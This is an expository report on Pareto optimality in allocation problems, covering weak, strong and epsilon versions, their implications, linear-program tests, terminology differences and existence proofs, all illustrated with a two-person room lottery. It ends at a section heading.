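# Weak, strong and epsilon-Pareto optimality in allocation problems: definitions, implications and existence proofs

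## Three standards of efficiency and how they are related

A division of goods is Pareto optimal, or Pareto efficient, if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. This is the usual test of efficiency in economics. The idea goes back to Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist, and people now also use it in voting theory, game theory and engineering design. It is a modest test that does not require weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and a very unequal division can pass. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives the standard example: if one person who always wants more receives everything, the division is Pareto optimal, because any change takes something away from that person.

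Two looser standards are also used. A division is weakly Pareto optimal if no other division would make everybody better off, and epsilon-Pareto optimal if no other division would make everybody better off by more than a fixed margin ε. In many textbook problems, weak and ordinary Pareto optimality are equivalent. They differ when each person can use only a limited amount, such as one room or one school place, and a division can then meet the looser standards while wasting a lot.

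### People, goods and allocations

An allocation problem starts with a finite number of people, numbered 1 to $n$, a fixed stock of goods, and rules about who can hold what. An *allocation* is a division of the stock that the rules permit. (The word can also be broader: CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, an introductory textbook chapter, applies it to the outcome of any economic interaction, including the profits of two rival firms.)

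Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2020), in *Fairness and Efficiency for Allocations with Participation Constraints*, set out a model in which person $i$ receives a share $x_i$, a list of the amounts of each good. The model caps the total amount that any one person can take, and the shares together use up the stock exactly. It covers cases ranging from an ordinary economy of divisible goods like flour or fuel, where the cap is very high, to people who need one room apiece, where the cap is one unit each.

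Each person $i$ has a utility function $u_i$ that assigns a number to every share they might receive, with higher numbers for shares they like more. In these models, a person's utility depends only on their own share, so Alice's utility does not fall because Bob got a nicer room, although she may envy him.

The *utility profile* of an allocation $x$ is the list of everyone's utilities, $(u_1(x_1), \dots, u_n(x_n))$. The *utility possibility set* is the set of all profiles that feasible allocations can produce. With two people, it can be drawn in the plane, with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Whether an allocation is efficient then depends on whether the set contains other points above its profile, to the right of it, or both.

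### Lotteries and the two-room example

If two people want the same room, any deterministic assignment disappoints one of them. The usual solution is to randomize the assignment. A *lottery*, or random allocation, is a probability distribution over feasible allocations. Each person judges it by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of their utilities from those allocations.

*Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* (Tröbst and Vazirani, 2024) studies the case where $n$ people must each get exactly one of $n$ goods. It uses a table of chances with one row per person and one column per good, where every row and every column sums to 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, every such table can be produced by a lottery over definite assignments, so it is safe to reason about the table alone. *Existence and Optimality of Envy-Free random allocations* (Vakarova, 2026) points out that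 when people can receive several goods under more complicated rules, there may be no lottery that respects the rules and gives each person the chances in the table. It therefore starts from lotteries over whole allocations and calculates each person's chances from them.

When an allocation is random, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Tröbst and Vazirani give the example of two students who both prefer course 1 to course 2, one with utilities 10 and 1, the other with utilities 10 and 9. A mechanism that uses only rankings treats these students the same, although getting course 2 instead of course 1 lowers the first student's utility by 9 and the second's by only 1.

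The smallest example that separates Pareto optimality from its weak version has two people and two rooms. Alice values rooms A and B at 1 each. Bob values A at 2 and B at 1. Each of them gets one room, so there are only two definite allocations, and a single number describes every lottery: $p$, Alice's chance of room A. Bob then has room A with probability $1-p$. Their expected utilities are

$$\text{Alice: } p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 1 = 1, \qquad \text{Bob: } p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 2 = 2-p.$$

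The utility possibility set is the vertical line segment from (1, 1) to (1, 2). Alice is *satiated* at every point on it, meaning that no share available to her would give her higher utility.

An allocation is fair in the sense of being *envy-free* if no person prefers another's share to their own. For lotteries, we compare people's chances before the draw. Alice never envies Bob because she values all rooms equally. Bob values Alice's chances at $2p + (1-p) = 1+p$ and his own at $2-p$, so the allocation is envy-free exactly when $p \le 1/2$. A fair coin toss is therefore envy-free, even though Bob will envy Alice afterwards if he gets room B.

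### The three definitions

Under each of the three standards that Echenique and colleagues define, an allocation $x$ is efficient if no feasible allocation $y$ improves on it in the way that standard specifies.

- $x$ is **Pareto optimal** (PO) if there is no allocation $y$ with $u_i(y_i) \ge u_i(x_i)$ for all $i$ and $u_i(y_i) > u_i(x_i)$ for at least one $i$.
- $x$ is **weakly Pareto optimal** (weak PO) if there is no allocation $y$ with $u_i(y_i) > u_i(x_i)$ for all $i$.
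- $x$ is **epsilon-Pareto optimal** (ε-PO), for a given number $\varepsilon > 0$, if there is no allocation $y$ with $u_i(y_i) > u_i(x_i) + \varepsilon$ for all $i$.

In the two-room example, every $p$ is weakly PO because no lottery can raise Alice's utility above 1, so none can make both people strictly better off. But only $p = 0$ is PO. For any larger $p$, giving Bob room A for certain raises his utility from $2-p$ to 2 without lowering Alice's.

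| Alice's chance of room A | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Bob's value for Alice's chances | Weakly PO | PO | Envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes | no | yes |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | no | no |

Echenique and colleagues describe the general pattern. When there is a limit on what each person can consume, a weakly PO allocation can still be wasteful. The existing goods could make some people strictly better off, but not everybody, because somebody is satiated. For example, if Alice can gain nothing, the allocation is weakly PO even if a hundred other people are all in the wrong rooms.

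ε-PO does not differ from weak PO in this example, so it takes a small change to see it at work. Suppose Alice now values room B at 2 and room A at 1, so that she and Bob want different rooms. With $p$ still her chance of room A, both have expected utility $2-p$, and moving to $p=0$ gives each of them $p$ more. Only $p=0$ is weakly PO now. But the allocation is ε-PO whenever $p \le \varepsilon$, since nobody can then gain by more than ε. With ε = 0.05, a one per cent chance of the wrong rooms passes.

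The margin ε limits only the gain that everyone can have at once, not how much an allocation wastes. In the original example at $p=1$, Bob has the worse room for certain and could gain a whole unit of utility without any loss to Alice, yet the allocation is ε-PO for every ε, however small.

### The chain of implications

PO implies weak PO, which in turn implies ε-PO for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Both implications are easiest to prove by contrapositive.

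If $x$ is not weakly PO, then some allocation $y$ makes everyone strictly better off. This $y$ leaves everyone at least as well off and someone better off, so $x$ is not PO. If $x$ is not ε-PO, then some $y$ raises each person's utility by more than ε. Since ε is positive, $y$ makes everyone strictly better off, so $x$ is not weakly PO.

For a similar reason, ε-PO is a weaker requirement when ε is larger. Suppose $\varepsilon < \varepsilon'$ and $x$ is ε-PO. Then no allocation raises everyone's utility by more than ε, so none raises it by more than $\varepsilon'$, and $x$ is also $\varepsilon'$-PO.

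Neither implication in the chain runs in reverse. The fair coin toss in the two-room example is weakly PO without being PO, and in the changed version, where Alice and Bob want different rooms, $p = 0.01$ is ε-PO for ε = 0.05 without being weakly PO. There is a partial converse, though:

**An allocation is weakly PO exactly when it is ε-PO for every ε > 0.**

Weak PO implies ε-PO for every $\varepsilon > 0$ by the second link of the chain. For the converse, suppose $x$ is not weakly PO. Then some allocation $y$ gives each person $i$ a positive gain $g_i = u_i(y_i) - u_i(x_i)$. Let $g$ be the smallest of these gains, which is positive because there are finitely many people. Every person gains at least $g$, which is more than $\varepsilon = g/2$, so $x$ is not ε-PO for this ε. An allocation that is ε-PO for every $\varepsilon > 0$ is therefore weakly PO.

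The proof requires a finite number of people, but it doesn't require continuity or a particular shape of the utility possibility set. For example, suppose there are infinitely many people and only one alternative allocation, which would raise person n's utility by 1/n. Everyone would gain, so the present allocation is not weakly PO. But for any ε > 0, everyone with n > 1/ε would gain less than ε, so the present allocation is ε-PO for every ε > 0.

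The statement also concerns a single allocation that is ε-PO for every ε. Showing that *some* ε-PO allocation exists for each ε does not establish this, because the allocation may change with ε. Deriving a single weakly PO allocation from these takes a further argument about limits.

PO and weak PO depend only on how each person ranks the allocations, so multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 doesn't change which allocations satisfy them. It can change which allocations are ε-PO, because a gain that was below the margin may now exceed it.

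A theorem that assumes an allocation is efficient applies to more allocations if it assumes only weak PO rather than PO. For example, Border's (2019) lecture notes, *The welfare theorems and the core of an economy*, prove the second welfare theorem, which states that under certain convexity assumptions each efficient allocation has a set of prices that supports it. Border defines efficiency as PO, but the proof uses only the fact that no feasible allocation makes everyone better off, which is weak PO, so it also covers allocations that are weakly PO but not PO. When efficiency is the conclusion of a theorem, proving weak PO establishes less than proving PO.

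### Names that change their meaning

The adjectives "weak", "strong" and "strict" are easy to confuse in this literature. Boehmer and Dierking (2026), in *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*, call a change a strong Pareto improvement if everybody gains, and a weak one if somebody gains and nobody loses. An allocation that admits no strong improvement is then *weakly* PO, and one that admits no weak improvement is *strongly* PO. The adjectives switch because every strong improvement is also a weak one, so ruling out only strong improvements is a weaker requirement. Vakarova likewise defines weak efficiency as the absence of strong Pareto improvements.

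Other works use "strong" for changes in which somebody gains and nobody loses, which Boehmer and Dierking would call weak improvements. In ethics, Hedden's *Parity and Pareto* states the Strong Pareto principle as the claim that if one thing is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, then it is better overall. An axiom of the same name in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) concerns the same kind of change. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) calls such a change "strict", which a reader could easily take to mean that everybody gains, and uses "weak" for any change in which nobody loses, even if nobody gains.

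The meaning of "weakly dominated" also varies. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026), an outcome is weakly Pareto dominated if there is another outcome that every person strictly prefers, and a rule that avoids such outcomes is called "Pareto efficient", which elsewhere would normally mean PO. Border instead calls an allocation "weakly blocked" when a group of people, trading only what they own, could make at least one member better off and none worse off, and "blocked" when they could make every member better off.

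"Strong Pareto optimality" has a more stable meaning. It is usually plain PO, both in Boehmer and Dierking's paper and in engineering-style optimisation such as *GaussianPSL* (2025), which has competing objectives in place of people. With ε it is again best to check the formula. Some authors call an outcome ε-Pareto efficient if no alternative leaves everyone at least as well off and multiplies somebody's utility by at least $1+\varepsilon$. This definition does exclude the wasteful allocation at $p=1$ in the two-room example for every ε up to 1, because Bob's utility could double with no loss to Alice.

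### Why existence proofs make the difference matter

Proofs that an efficient allocation exists often establish a weaker form of efficiency than readers assume. The main theorem of Echenique and colleagues concerns allocations that are efficient, fair in a suitable sense and respect each person's guaranteed minimum utility, and it has three versions. If the utility functions are concave, an ε-PO allocation of this kind exists for every ε, with the other two properties also holding up to ε. A limiting argument then gives a weakly PO one. They prove PO only for linear utilities, which include expected utility, and they use a different proof. Vakarova proves that a weakly PO and envy-free lottery exists in a much more general setting, and states the result in those terms. But when she applies it to assigning delivery orders to drivers, she writes that there is a way to allocate them "efficiently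 and fairly", which the theorem supports only if "efficiently" means weakly PO. In the two-room example, the fair coin toss is weakly PO and envy-free, but Bob could have half a unit more without making Alice worse off.

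## Testing an allocation and choosing an epsilon

The three definitions compare an allocation with every feasible alternative, and there are usually infinitely many. Solving two optimisation problems makes all of these comparisons at once. The optimal values also measure how much better off people could be.

Let $x$ be the allocation being tested. Person $i$'s gain from replacing $x$ with an alternative $y$ is $d_i(y) = u_i(y_i) - u_i(x_i)$, which is negative if $i$ loses. The *common gain* of $x$ is the largest amount by which every person can gain at once. The *total gain* is the largest possible sum of gains when nobody loses.

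$$c(x) = \sup_y \, \min_i d_i(y), \qquad T(x) = \sup_y \Big\{ \sum_i d_i(y) \;:\; d_i(y) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i \Big\}$$

The supremum (sup) of a set of values is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, and it equals the maximum if there is one. Neither $c(x)$ nor $T(x)$ can be negative, because $y = x$ is always available and gives everyone a gain of 0.

### Reading the two numbers

An allocation $x$ is weakly PO exactly when its common gain $c(x)$ is 0. If some $y$ makes everyone strictly better off, then the smallest gain at $y$ is positive, and so is $c(x)$. If no such $y$ exists, the smallest gain is at most 0 at every $y$, and $c(x) = 0$. The same argument with ε in place of 0 shows that $x$ is ε-PO exactly when $c(x) \le \varepsilon$, so computing $c(x)$ once is enough to test $x$ for every ε.

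An allocation $x$ is PO exactly when its total gain $T(x)$ is 0. If some $y$ makes a person better off and nobody worse off, the gains from moving to $y$ add up to more than 0, so $T(x) > 0$. If there is no such $y$, every alternative that makes nobody worse off gives everyone a gain of exactly 0, so $T(x) = 0$.

When only Bob can gain, the two tests give different results, because his gain raises the sum of the gains but not the smallest gain. *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) gives the general rule for functions that combine several objectives into one number. If the function improves whenever every objective improves, its optimal solutions are weakly efficient. If it improves whenever one objective improves and none gets worse, they are efficient.

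If everyone can gain $t$ at once, the gains add up to at least $nt$, so $T(x) \ge n\,c(x)$. A small total gain therefore implies a small common gain. No such bound holds in the other direction, because the total gain can be very large while the common gain is 0.

### Linear programs for lotteries

Suppose there are finitely many definite allocations, numbered $k = 1, \dots, K$, and any lottery over them is feasible. A lottery is then a list of probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$. Let $u_i(k)$ be person $i$'s utility in definite allocation $k$, and let $v_i$ be their expected utility at $x$. The common gain is the solution of

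$$\max\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k q_k u_i(k) \ge v_i + t \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad \sum_k q_k = 1, \quad q_k \ge 0,$$

and the total gain is the solution of

$$\max\; \sum_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k q_k u_i(k) - s_i = v_i \;\text{ and }\; s_i \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad \sum_k q_k = 1, \quad q_k \ge 0.$$

Here $s_i$ is person $i$'s gain. Both problems are linear programs because the $u_i(k)$ and $v_i$ are fixed numbers, and the unknowns $q_k$, $t$ and $s_i$ enter only through sums with constant coefficients. The gains are bounded, so each program has a maximum, which standard software can find.

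The list of definite allocations can be long, since ten people and ten rooms give 3,628,800 of them. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the programs can instead use the table of 100 chances, one for each person and room, and require that no entry is negative and that every row and column sums to 1. These conditions are also linear.

For the fair coin toss in the two-room example, $p = 1/2$, Alice's expected utility is 1 and Bob's is 1.5. Let $q$ be Alice's chance of room A in the alternative lottery, which gives her 1 and Bob $2-q$. The constraints of the common-gain program are

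$$1 \ge 1 + t, \qquad 2 - q \ge 1.5 + t.$$

The first program allows no $t$ above 0, and $t = 0$ works for any $q \le 1/2$, so the common gain is 0. In the second program, Alice's gain is 0 and Bob's is $0.5 - q$, so the total gain is largest at $q = 0$, where it is 0.5. Both results agree with the earlier verdict on the coin toss. The solution to the second program is also the lottery that improves on the coin toss by giving Bob room A for certain.

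The first program also has many solutions that give Bob different utilities, which is a sign that the tested allocation is not PO. A lemma in *Bishop-Phelps Type Scalarization for Vector Optimization in Real Topological-Linear Spaces* (2024) implies that if $x$ is PO, every solution of the common-gain problem has the same utility profile as $x$. So if the common gain is 0 and some solution $y$ has a different profile, $x$ is not PO, because $y$ makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

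If Bob's utilities are multiplied by 1,000, he values room A at 2,000 and room B at 1,000. Alice's constraint is unchanged and the common gain is still 0, but the total gain is 500. The coin toss is still ε-PO with ε = 0.000001, although Bob could gain 500 units without making Alice worse off. Even a very small ε therefore does not limit how much one person can miss out on.

### Where the tests come from

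The total-gain test is usually named after Harold Benson, who published on it in 1978, but it dates back to at least 1961. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1983), in *Pareto-Optimality, Efficiency Analysis and Empirical Production Functions*, point to chapter IX of a 1961 book by Charnes and Cooper, which contains the theorem that a point is PO exactly when it solves this problem. Later papers credit the problem differently. Soleimani-damaneh and Zamani (2016), in *On Benson's scalarization in multiobjective optimization*, describe it as "introduced by Benson", while Shukla, Dutta and colleagues (2016), in *On a Practical Notion of Geoffrion Proper Optimality in Multicriteria Optimization*, credit it to Guddat and colleagues.

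Benson also showed that, under convexity, no *properly* efficient solutions exist when the total gain is infinite. A properly efficient solution is an efficient solution at which the rate of exchange between one objective's gain and another's loss is bounded. Zamani and Soleimani-damaneh (2019) recount this result in *Proper efficiency, scalarization and transformation in multi-objective optimization*, and an earlier paper of theirs removed the convexity assumption. With lotteries over finitely many allocations, the total gain is always finite.

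Charnes and colleagues used the test to compare organisations that turn several inputs into several outputs. In one of their examples, two organisations each produce one unit of output. The first uses 1 unit of one input and 2 of another, and the second uses 1 and 4. The second organisation therefore wastes two units of the second input. Ratio measures, which are based on an equal proportional cut in all inputs, need a special adjustment to detect this waste because the first input cannot be cut. The total-gain test detects it directly because the possible savings sum to 2. The first input has the same role as Alice in the two-room example.

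The common gain is a special case of the Pascoletti–Serafini problem in optimisation theory, which is to find how far one can move from a given point in a given direction before no feasible solution does at least as well on every objective. If the starting point is the profile of $x$ and the direction has a 1 for each person, the distance is the common gain. *Scalarization in vector optimization by functions with uniform sublevel sets* (2016) credits Brosowski with using this direction to identify weakly efficient points, and Bernau with using other positive directions.

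### Versions of epsilon-optimality

*Cone characterizations of approximate solutions in real-vector optimization* (Engau and Wiecek, 2005) traces ε-efficiency in problems with several objectives to Loridan (1984). An allocation passes Loridan's version if no alternative gives everyone a gain of at least ε and someone a gain of more than ε. Shukla and colleagues call this version "ε-Pareto optimal", and use "weak ε-Pareto optimal" for what this report calls ε-PO. Engau and Wiecek's definition is slightly stricter than Loridan's, because an allocation also fails if some alternative gives everyone a gain of exactly ε.

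In another version, $x$ passes if the total gain $T(x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In the proportional version, which applies to positive utilities, $x$ passes if no alternative multiplies somebody's utility by a factor of at least $1+\varepsilon$ while leaving nobody worse off.

All but the last have a common form. Each specifies a set $D$ of lists of gains, and $x$ passes if no feasible alternative has a list of gains in $D$. This is essentially how Engau and Wiecek treat the subject, and it makes the implications easy to see: if one version's set contains another's, the version with the larger set is at least as strict. With two or more people, the sets grow in this order:

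1. Everyone gains more than ε (ε-PO).
2. Everyone gains at least ε and someone gains more (Loridan).
3. Everyone gains at least ε (Engau and Wiecek).
4. Nobody loses and the gains sum to more than ε (total gain).
5. Nobody loses and someone gains (PO).

PO implies that the total gain is at most ε, which implies Engau and Wiecek's version, which implies Loridan's, which implies ε-PO. Weak PO also implies Engau and Wiecek's version, because a change that gives everyone a gain of at least ε makes everyone strictly better off. But neither weak PO nor a total gain of at most ε implies the other. The coin toss is weakly PO and has a total gain of 0.5. In the changed example, where Alice values room B at 2 and room A at 1, $p = 0.01$ has a total gain of 0.02 but is not weakly PO.

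The first three definitions differ only when someone's gain is exactly ε. Take the changed example with $p = 0.05$ and ε = 0.05. Moving to $p = 0$ gives both people exactly 0.05 more, so the allocation passes ε-PO and Loridan's version but fails Engau and Wiecek's. If Bob's utilities double, he gains 0.1 while Alice still gains 0.05, and the allocation now fails Loridan's version as well. Any allocation that is ε-PO passes all three for every larger ε. Requiring Loridan's definition for every ε > 0 yields only weak PO, even though it shares PO's "at least" for everyone and "more" for someone. Requiring a total gain of at most ε for every ε > 0 yields PO.

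The proportional version also implies PO if it holds for every ε > 0. How it compares with the other versions depends on the size of the utilities. If everyone has utility 100 and the only alternative gives everyone 101, the allocation passes the proportional version with ε = 0.05, since everyone would gain only one per cent, but it is not ε-PO for that ε. The table shows the values of ε for which the coin toss passes, first with the original utilities and then with two changes to Bob's.

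| Version | Original utilities | Bob's utilities times 1,000 | Bob's utilities plus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-PO | every ε > 0 | every ε > 0 | every ε > 0 |
| Loridan | every ε > 0 | every ε > 0 | every ε > 0 |
| Total gain at most ε | ε ≥ 0.5 | ε ≥ 500 | ε ≥ 0.5 |
| Proportional | ε > 1/3 | ε > 1/3 | ε above about 0.005 |

A solution can also count as approximately efficient if it is close to an efficient one. With one objective, a solution within ε of the optimum is acceptable. The natural extension to several objectives is to require every approximate solution to lie within ε of an efficient one, and every efficient solution to lie within ε of an approximate one. White (1986), in *Epsilon efficiency*, showed that some methods then in use do not meet this requirement. He introduced six definitions of ε-efficient sets and examined them for five methods of generating efficient solutions.

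The coin toss, for example, is ε-PO for every ε, yet the only PO profile is (1, 2), which is half a unit away, or 500 units away after the rescaling. A bound on the total gain does guarantee a nearby PO profile if some $y$ attains $T(x)$. This $y$ is PO, since any improvement on it would have a larger sum, and its profile differs from that of $x$ by gains that add up to $T(x)$. So if $T(x) \le \varepsilon$, there is a PO profile within ε. The converse is false. Suppose the feasible profiles fill a quarter of a disc of radius 1, with Alice's and Bob's utilities as the two axes. The profile (0.995, 0) is within 0.005 of the PO profile (1, 0), but Bob could gain about 0.1 there without any loss to Alice.

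*Existence and Optimality Conditions for Approximate Solutions to Vector Optimization Problems* (2012) introduces a notion of ε-efficiency that includes various earlier ones as special cases, so one existence result or optimality condition applies to several of them. However, whether a small ε rules out waste still depends on which special case one picks.

Shukla and colleagues rule it out by adding a number $M$ that limits trade-offs. The allocation must pass Loridan's version, and whenever a change makes person $i$ gain more than ε, some person $j$ must gain less than ε (or lose), with $i$'s excess over ε at most $M$ times $j$'s shortfall from ε. If nobody loses, $j$'s shortfall is at most ε, so $i$ gains at most $(1+M)\varepsilon$. With $M = 1$, the coin toss passes only for ε ≥ 0.25, or ε ≥ 250 after the rescaling. $M$ must be the same for all allocations and all ε. If each allocation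 can have its own $M$, allocations that pass for smaller and smaller ε may still approach one that is only weakly PO.

### What the units do to epsilon

PO and weak PO depend only on rankings, so applying any increasing function to each person's utility, not just changing its unit, leaves them unchanged. Zamani and Soleimani-damaneh cite this as a known result for efficient solutions, and give an example in which an order-preserving rescaling changes the set of properly efficient ones, because properness involves rates of exchange, which depend on the scale.

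With lotteries, the increasing function has to act on the expected utilities. Suppose Carol values three rooms at 0, 1 and 2. She is indifferent between the middle room and an even chance of the best and the worst. Squaring her values before averaging makes the rooms worth 0, 1 and 4, so the even chance is worth 2 and she now prefers it to the middle room. Because her preferences have changed, different lotteries may be PO. Only multiplying the room values by a positive number and adding a constant is sure to preserve her preferences over lotteries.

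ε-PO survives the added constant, which cancels in every difference, but not the multiplication. The same goes for Loridan's version and the total gain. For the proportional version it is the other way round: multiplication cancels in the ratios and an added constant does not, as the last column of the table shows. Expected utility theory fixes neither the unit nor the zero point, so none of these versions follows from people's preferences alone.

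Choosing an ε requires a unit of utility. Using a single ε for everybody also assumes that a gain of 0.05 for Alice is in some sense the same size as a gain of 0.05 for Bob. If utilities are the sums of money people would pay for their shares, ε is a sum of money. Without such a common unit, one can rescale each person's utility so that their worst possible share is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, which makes ε a fraction of each person's range. This rescaling is a convention, and it gives somebody who barely cares which room they get the same weight as somebody who cares a great deal.

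Some check of this kind is necessary, because nobody can gain more than the distance from their worst share to their best. If ε is at least as large as that distance for even one person, every allocation is ε-PO. In the changed example, if Bob's utilities are divided by 1,000, he can gain at most 0.001. At ε = 0.05, even the allocation that gives both people the wrong room for certain is then ε-PO. After utilities are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, that allocation's common gain is 1, the largest possible.

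One can also give each person a separate margin $\varepsilon_i$, as Shukla and colleagues do. If Bob's unit changes, his margin changes with it and the verdict stays the same. With separate margins, Loridan's version has an advantage over ε-PO. Suppose Alice's margin is 0 and Bob's is 0.1 in the original two-room example. Giving Bob room A for certain gives Alice a gain of 0, which is at least her margin, and Bob a gain of 0.5, which is more than his, so the coin toss fails Loridan's version. The coin toss passes ε-PO, which would require Alice to gain more than 0, and she can't. Choosing the margins this way requires knowing who is satiated.

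If a theorem provides an ε-PO allocation for every ε > 0 in one set of utility units, it does so in all of them. Suppose $x$ is ε-PO in the old units, and the new units multiply each person's utility by some positive factor, the largest of which is $a$. Any gain above $a\varepsilon$ in the new units was a gain above ε in the old ones, so $x$ is $a\varepsilon$-PO in the new units. Since ε can be any positive number, so can $a\varepsilon$. Echenique and colleagues state their theorem for every ε > 0, so it does not depend on the units.

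### Epsilon-Pareto conditions for a decision maker

An ε can also loosen the Pareto principle when it is used to rank alternatives on behalf of a group. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone involved follows expected utility theory and the decision maker who does the ranking respects unanimous judgments, then the decision maker's utility function $u_0$ is a weighted sum of the people's utilities plus a constant. Leandro Nascimento's *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* allows small departures from unanimity. Its ε-Semistrong Pareto condition requires that if everybody finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, then $u_0(x) \ge u_0(y) - \varepsilon$.

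This condition holds exactly when some weighted sum with non-negative weights, plus a constant, stays within ε/2 of $u_0$ at every alternative. The bound is ε/2 because the difference between $u_0$ and the weighted sum alone has a range of at most ε, and the constant can be chosen to centre that range on zero. A companion condition, ε-Pareto Indifference, applies only when everybody is indifferent between $x$ and $y$. It gives the same bound but allows negative weights.

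The ε here is in the units of the decision maker's utility, $u_0$. Changing the unit of Bob's utility doesn't matter, because his weight can change to compensate, but changing the unit of $u_0$ does.

A stricter condition, ε-Strong Pareto, adds that $u_0(x) > u_0(y) - \varepsilon$ if at least one person also strictly prefers $x$. It can hold for every ε > 0 even when Strong Pareto fails. Suppose the decision maker in the two-room example considers only Alice. Then $u_0 = 1$ for every lottery, so giving Bob the better room does not change the ranking, which violates Strong Pareto. But ε-Strong Pareto holds because $1 > 1 - \varepsilon$ for every positive ε. In a similar example from Nascimento, putting a weight of at most ε on the neglected person makes all the weights positive.

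Nascimento also considers a condition closer in form to ε-PO, under which the decision maker has to side with the group only if each person $i$ gains at least some threshold $\varepsilon_i$. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the difference between $u_0$ and a weighted sum then varies by at most $\sum_i a_i \varepsilon_i$, where $a_i$ is person $i$'s weight. He prefers the version with a single ε on $u_0$, because this bound requires comparing the thresholds of different people.

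## Proving that an efficient allocation exists

The two tests in the previous section apply to a given allocation and do not guarantee that any allocation passes. An efficient allocation exists if a suitable maximum exists, and the usual proofs show that one does.

### Maximising a weighted sum

The standard proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the feasible set is compact, which in Euclidean space means that it is bounded and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Every sequence of feasible allocations then has a subsequence that converges to a feasible allocation. The feasible set in the model of Echenique and colleagues is compact because each amount lies between zero and a cap and the amounts add up to the stock. The set of lotteries over finitely many allocations is also compact.

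The second assumption is that each utility function is upper semicontinuous. This means that if a sequence of allocations converges to $x$, the utility at $x$ is at least as high as any level that the utilities along the sequence approach. Utility may jump up at the limit, but not down. Every continuous function is upper semicontinuous, and so is the utility of a baker who gets a bonus for having at least one full sack of flour. If the bonus requires strictly more than one sack, upper semicontinuity fails, because the bonus disappears when the amount falls to exactly one sack.

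Now give each person a weight $w_i > 0$ and let $W(x) = \sum_i w_i u_i(x_i)$.

1. Let $S$ be the supremum of $W$ over the feasible set, and choose feasible allocations $x^1, x^2, \dots$ for which $W(x^k)$ approaches $S$.
2. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a feasible allocation $x^*$.
3. $W$ is upper semicontinuous, because it is a sum of positive multiples of such functions. So $W(x^*) \ge S$, which means that $S$ is finite and $x^*$ attains it.
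4. If some $y$ made one person better off and nobody worse off, $W(y)$ would exceed $W(x^*)$, since every weight is positive. That is impossible, so $x^*$ is PO.

Only the first three steps use compactness and semicontinuity. Step 4 applies to any maximiser, however one finds it.

In the two-room example, $W = w_A + w_B(2-p)$, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are Alice's and Bob's weights. For positive weights the only maximiser is $p=0$. If Bob's weight is 0, the sum equals $w_A$ for every $p$, so even $p=1$ is a maximiser. In general, weights that are non-negative but not all positive deliver only weak PO: a change that benefits everyone still raises the sum, but a change that benefits only people with zero weight does not. (Positive weights have the opposite limitation, since they can miss some PO allocations, which a later section takes up.)

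### One person at a time

A second proof uses no weights. Let $F_1$ be the set of feasible allocations that give person 1 the highest possible utility. Let $F_2$ be the set of allocations in $F_1$ that are best for person 2, and so on up to $F_n$. None of these sets is empty, because an upper semicontinuous function has a maximum on a nonempty compact set and its maximisers also form a compact set.

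Every $x$ in $F_n$ is Pareto optimal. Suppose that $y$ leaves nobody worse off than $x$. Person 1 has the highest possible utility at $x$, so person 1 gains nothing and $y$ is also in $F_1$. Person 2 has the highest utility available within $F_1$, so person 2 gains nothing either, and $y$ is in $F_2$. Repeating this argument up to person $n$ shows that nobody gains.

If Alice goes first in the two-room example, she rules out no lottery, and Bob then selects $p=0$, so he loses nothing by going last. If both of them preferred room A, whoever went first would get it for certain. The method can therefore produce very unequal allocations, but it uses only each person's own ranking, so the units of utility don't matter.

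Successive maximisation also works with weighted sums of utilities. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that a utility profile is PO exactly when it survives a finite sequence of such maximisations, each carried out among the maximisers of the one before. The weights are non-negative in every round and all positive in the last. Maximising person by person is the special case that puts all the weight on one person in each round, followed by a last round of equal weights that changes nothing. The claim that every PO profile arises in this way depends on the utility possibility set being convex, which lotteries ensure.

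### Maximising the smallest utility

A planner who cares about the worst-off person may want to maximise $\min_i u_i(x_i)$. Under the same two assumptions, this objective has a maximum, and every maximiser is weakly PO because a change that benefits everyone raises the smallest utility. In the two-room example, however, the smallest utility is $\min(1, 2-p) = 1$ for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so every lottery is a maximiser, even $p=1$.

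Breaking ties by the next smallest utility, then the one after that, and so on, fixes this. At a given $p$ the utilities in increasing order are 1 and $2-p$. The first doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is largest at $p=0$. The same method works in general. If $y$ leaves nobody worse off than $x$ and makes somebody better off, then no entry in the ordered list of utilities falls and at least one rises. So $y$ has the larger entry at the first place where the two lists differ, and $x$ is not a maximiser. A maximiser exists because the second smallest utility, the third smallest and so on are upper semicontinuous if the individual utilities are.

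Breaking ties by the sum of utilities also guarantees PO but may select a different allocation. For example, the profiles (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.5, 10) have the same minimum, but the first has the larger second-smallest utility and the second has the larger sum.

| What is maximised | Maximisers in the two-room example | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with positive weights | $p=0$ | PO |
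| Alice's utility alone | every $p$ | weak PO |
| Bob's utility alone | $p=0$ | weak PO |
| Alice's utility, then Bob's | $p=0$ | PO |
| Smallest utility | every $p$ | weak PO |
| Smallest utility, then the next smallest | $p=0$ | PO |

Maximising Bob's utility alone happens to give a PO allocation here, but only because Alice has nothing to lose.

### A feasible set without its edge

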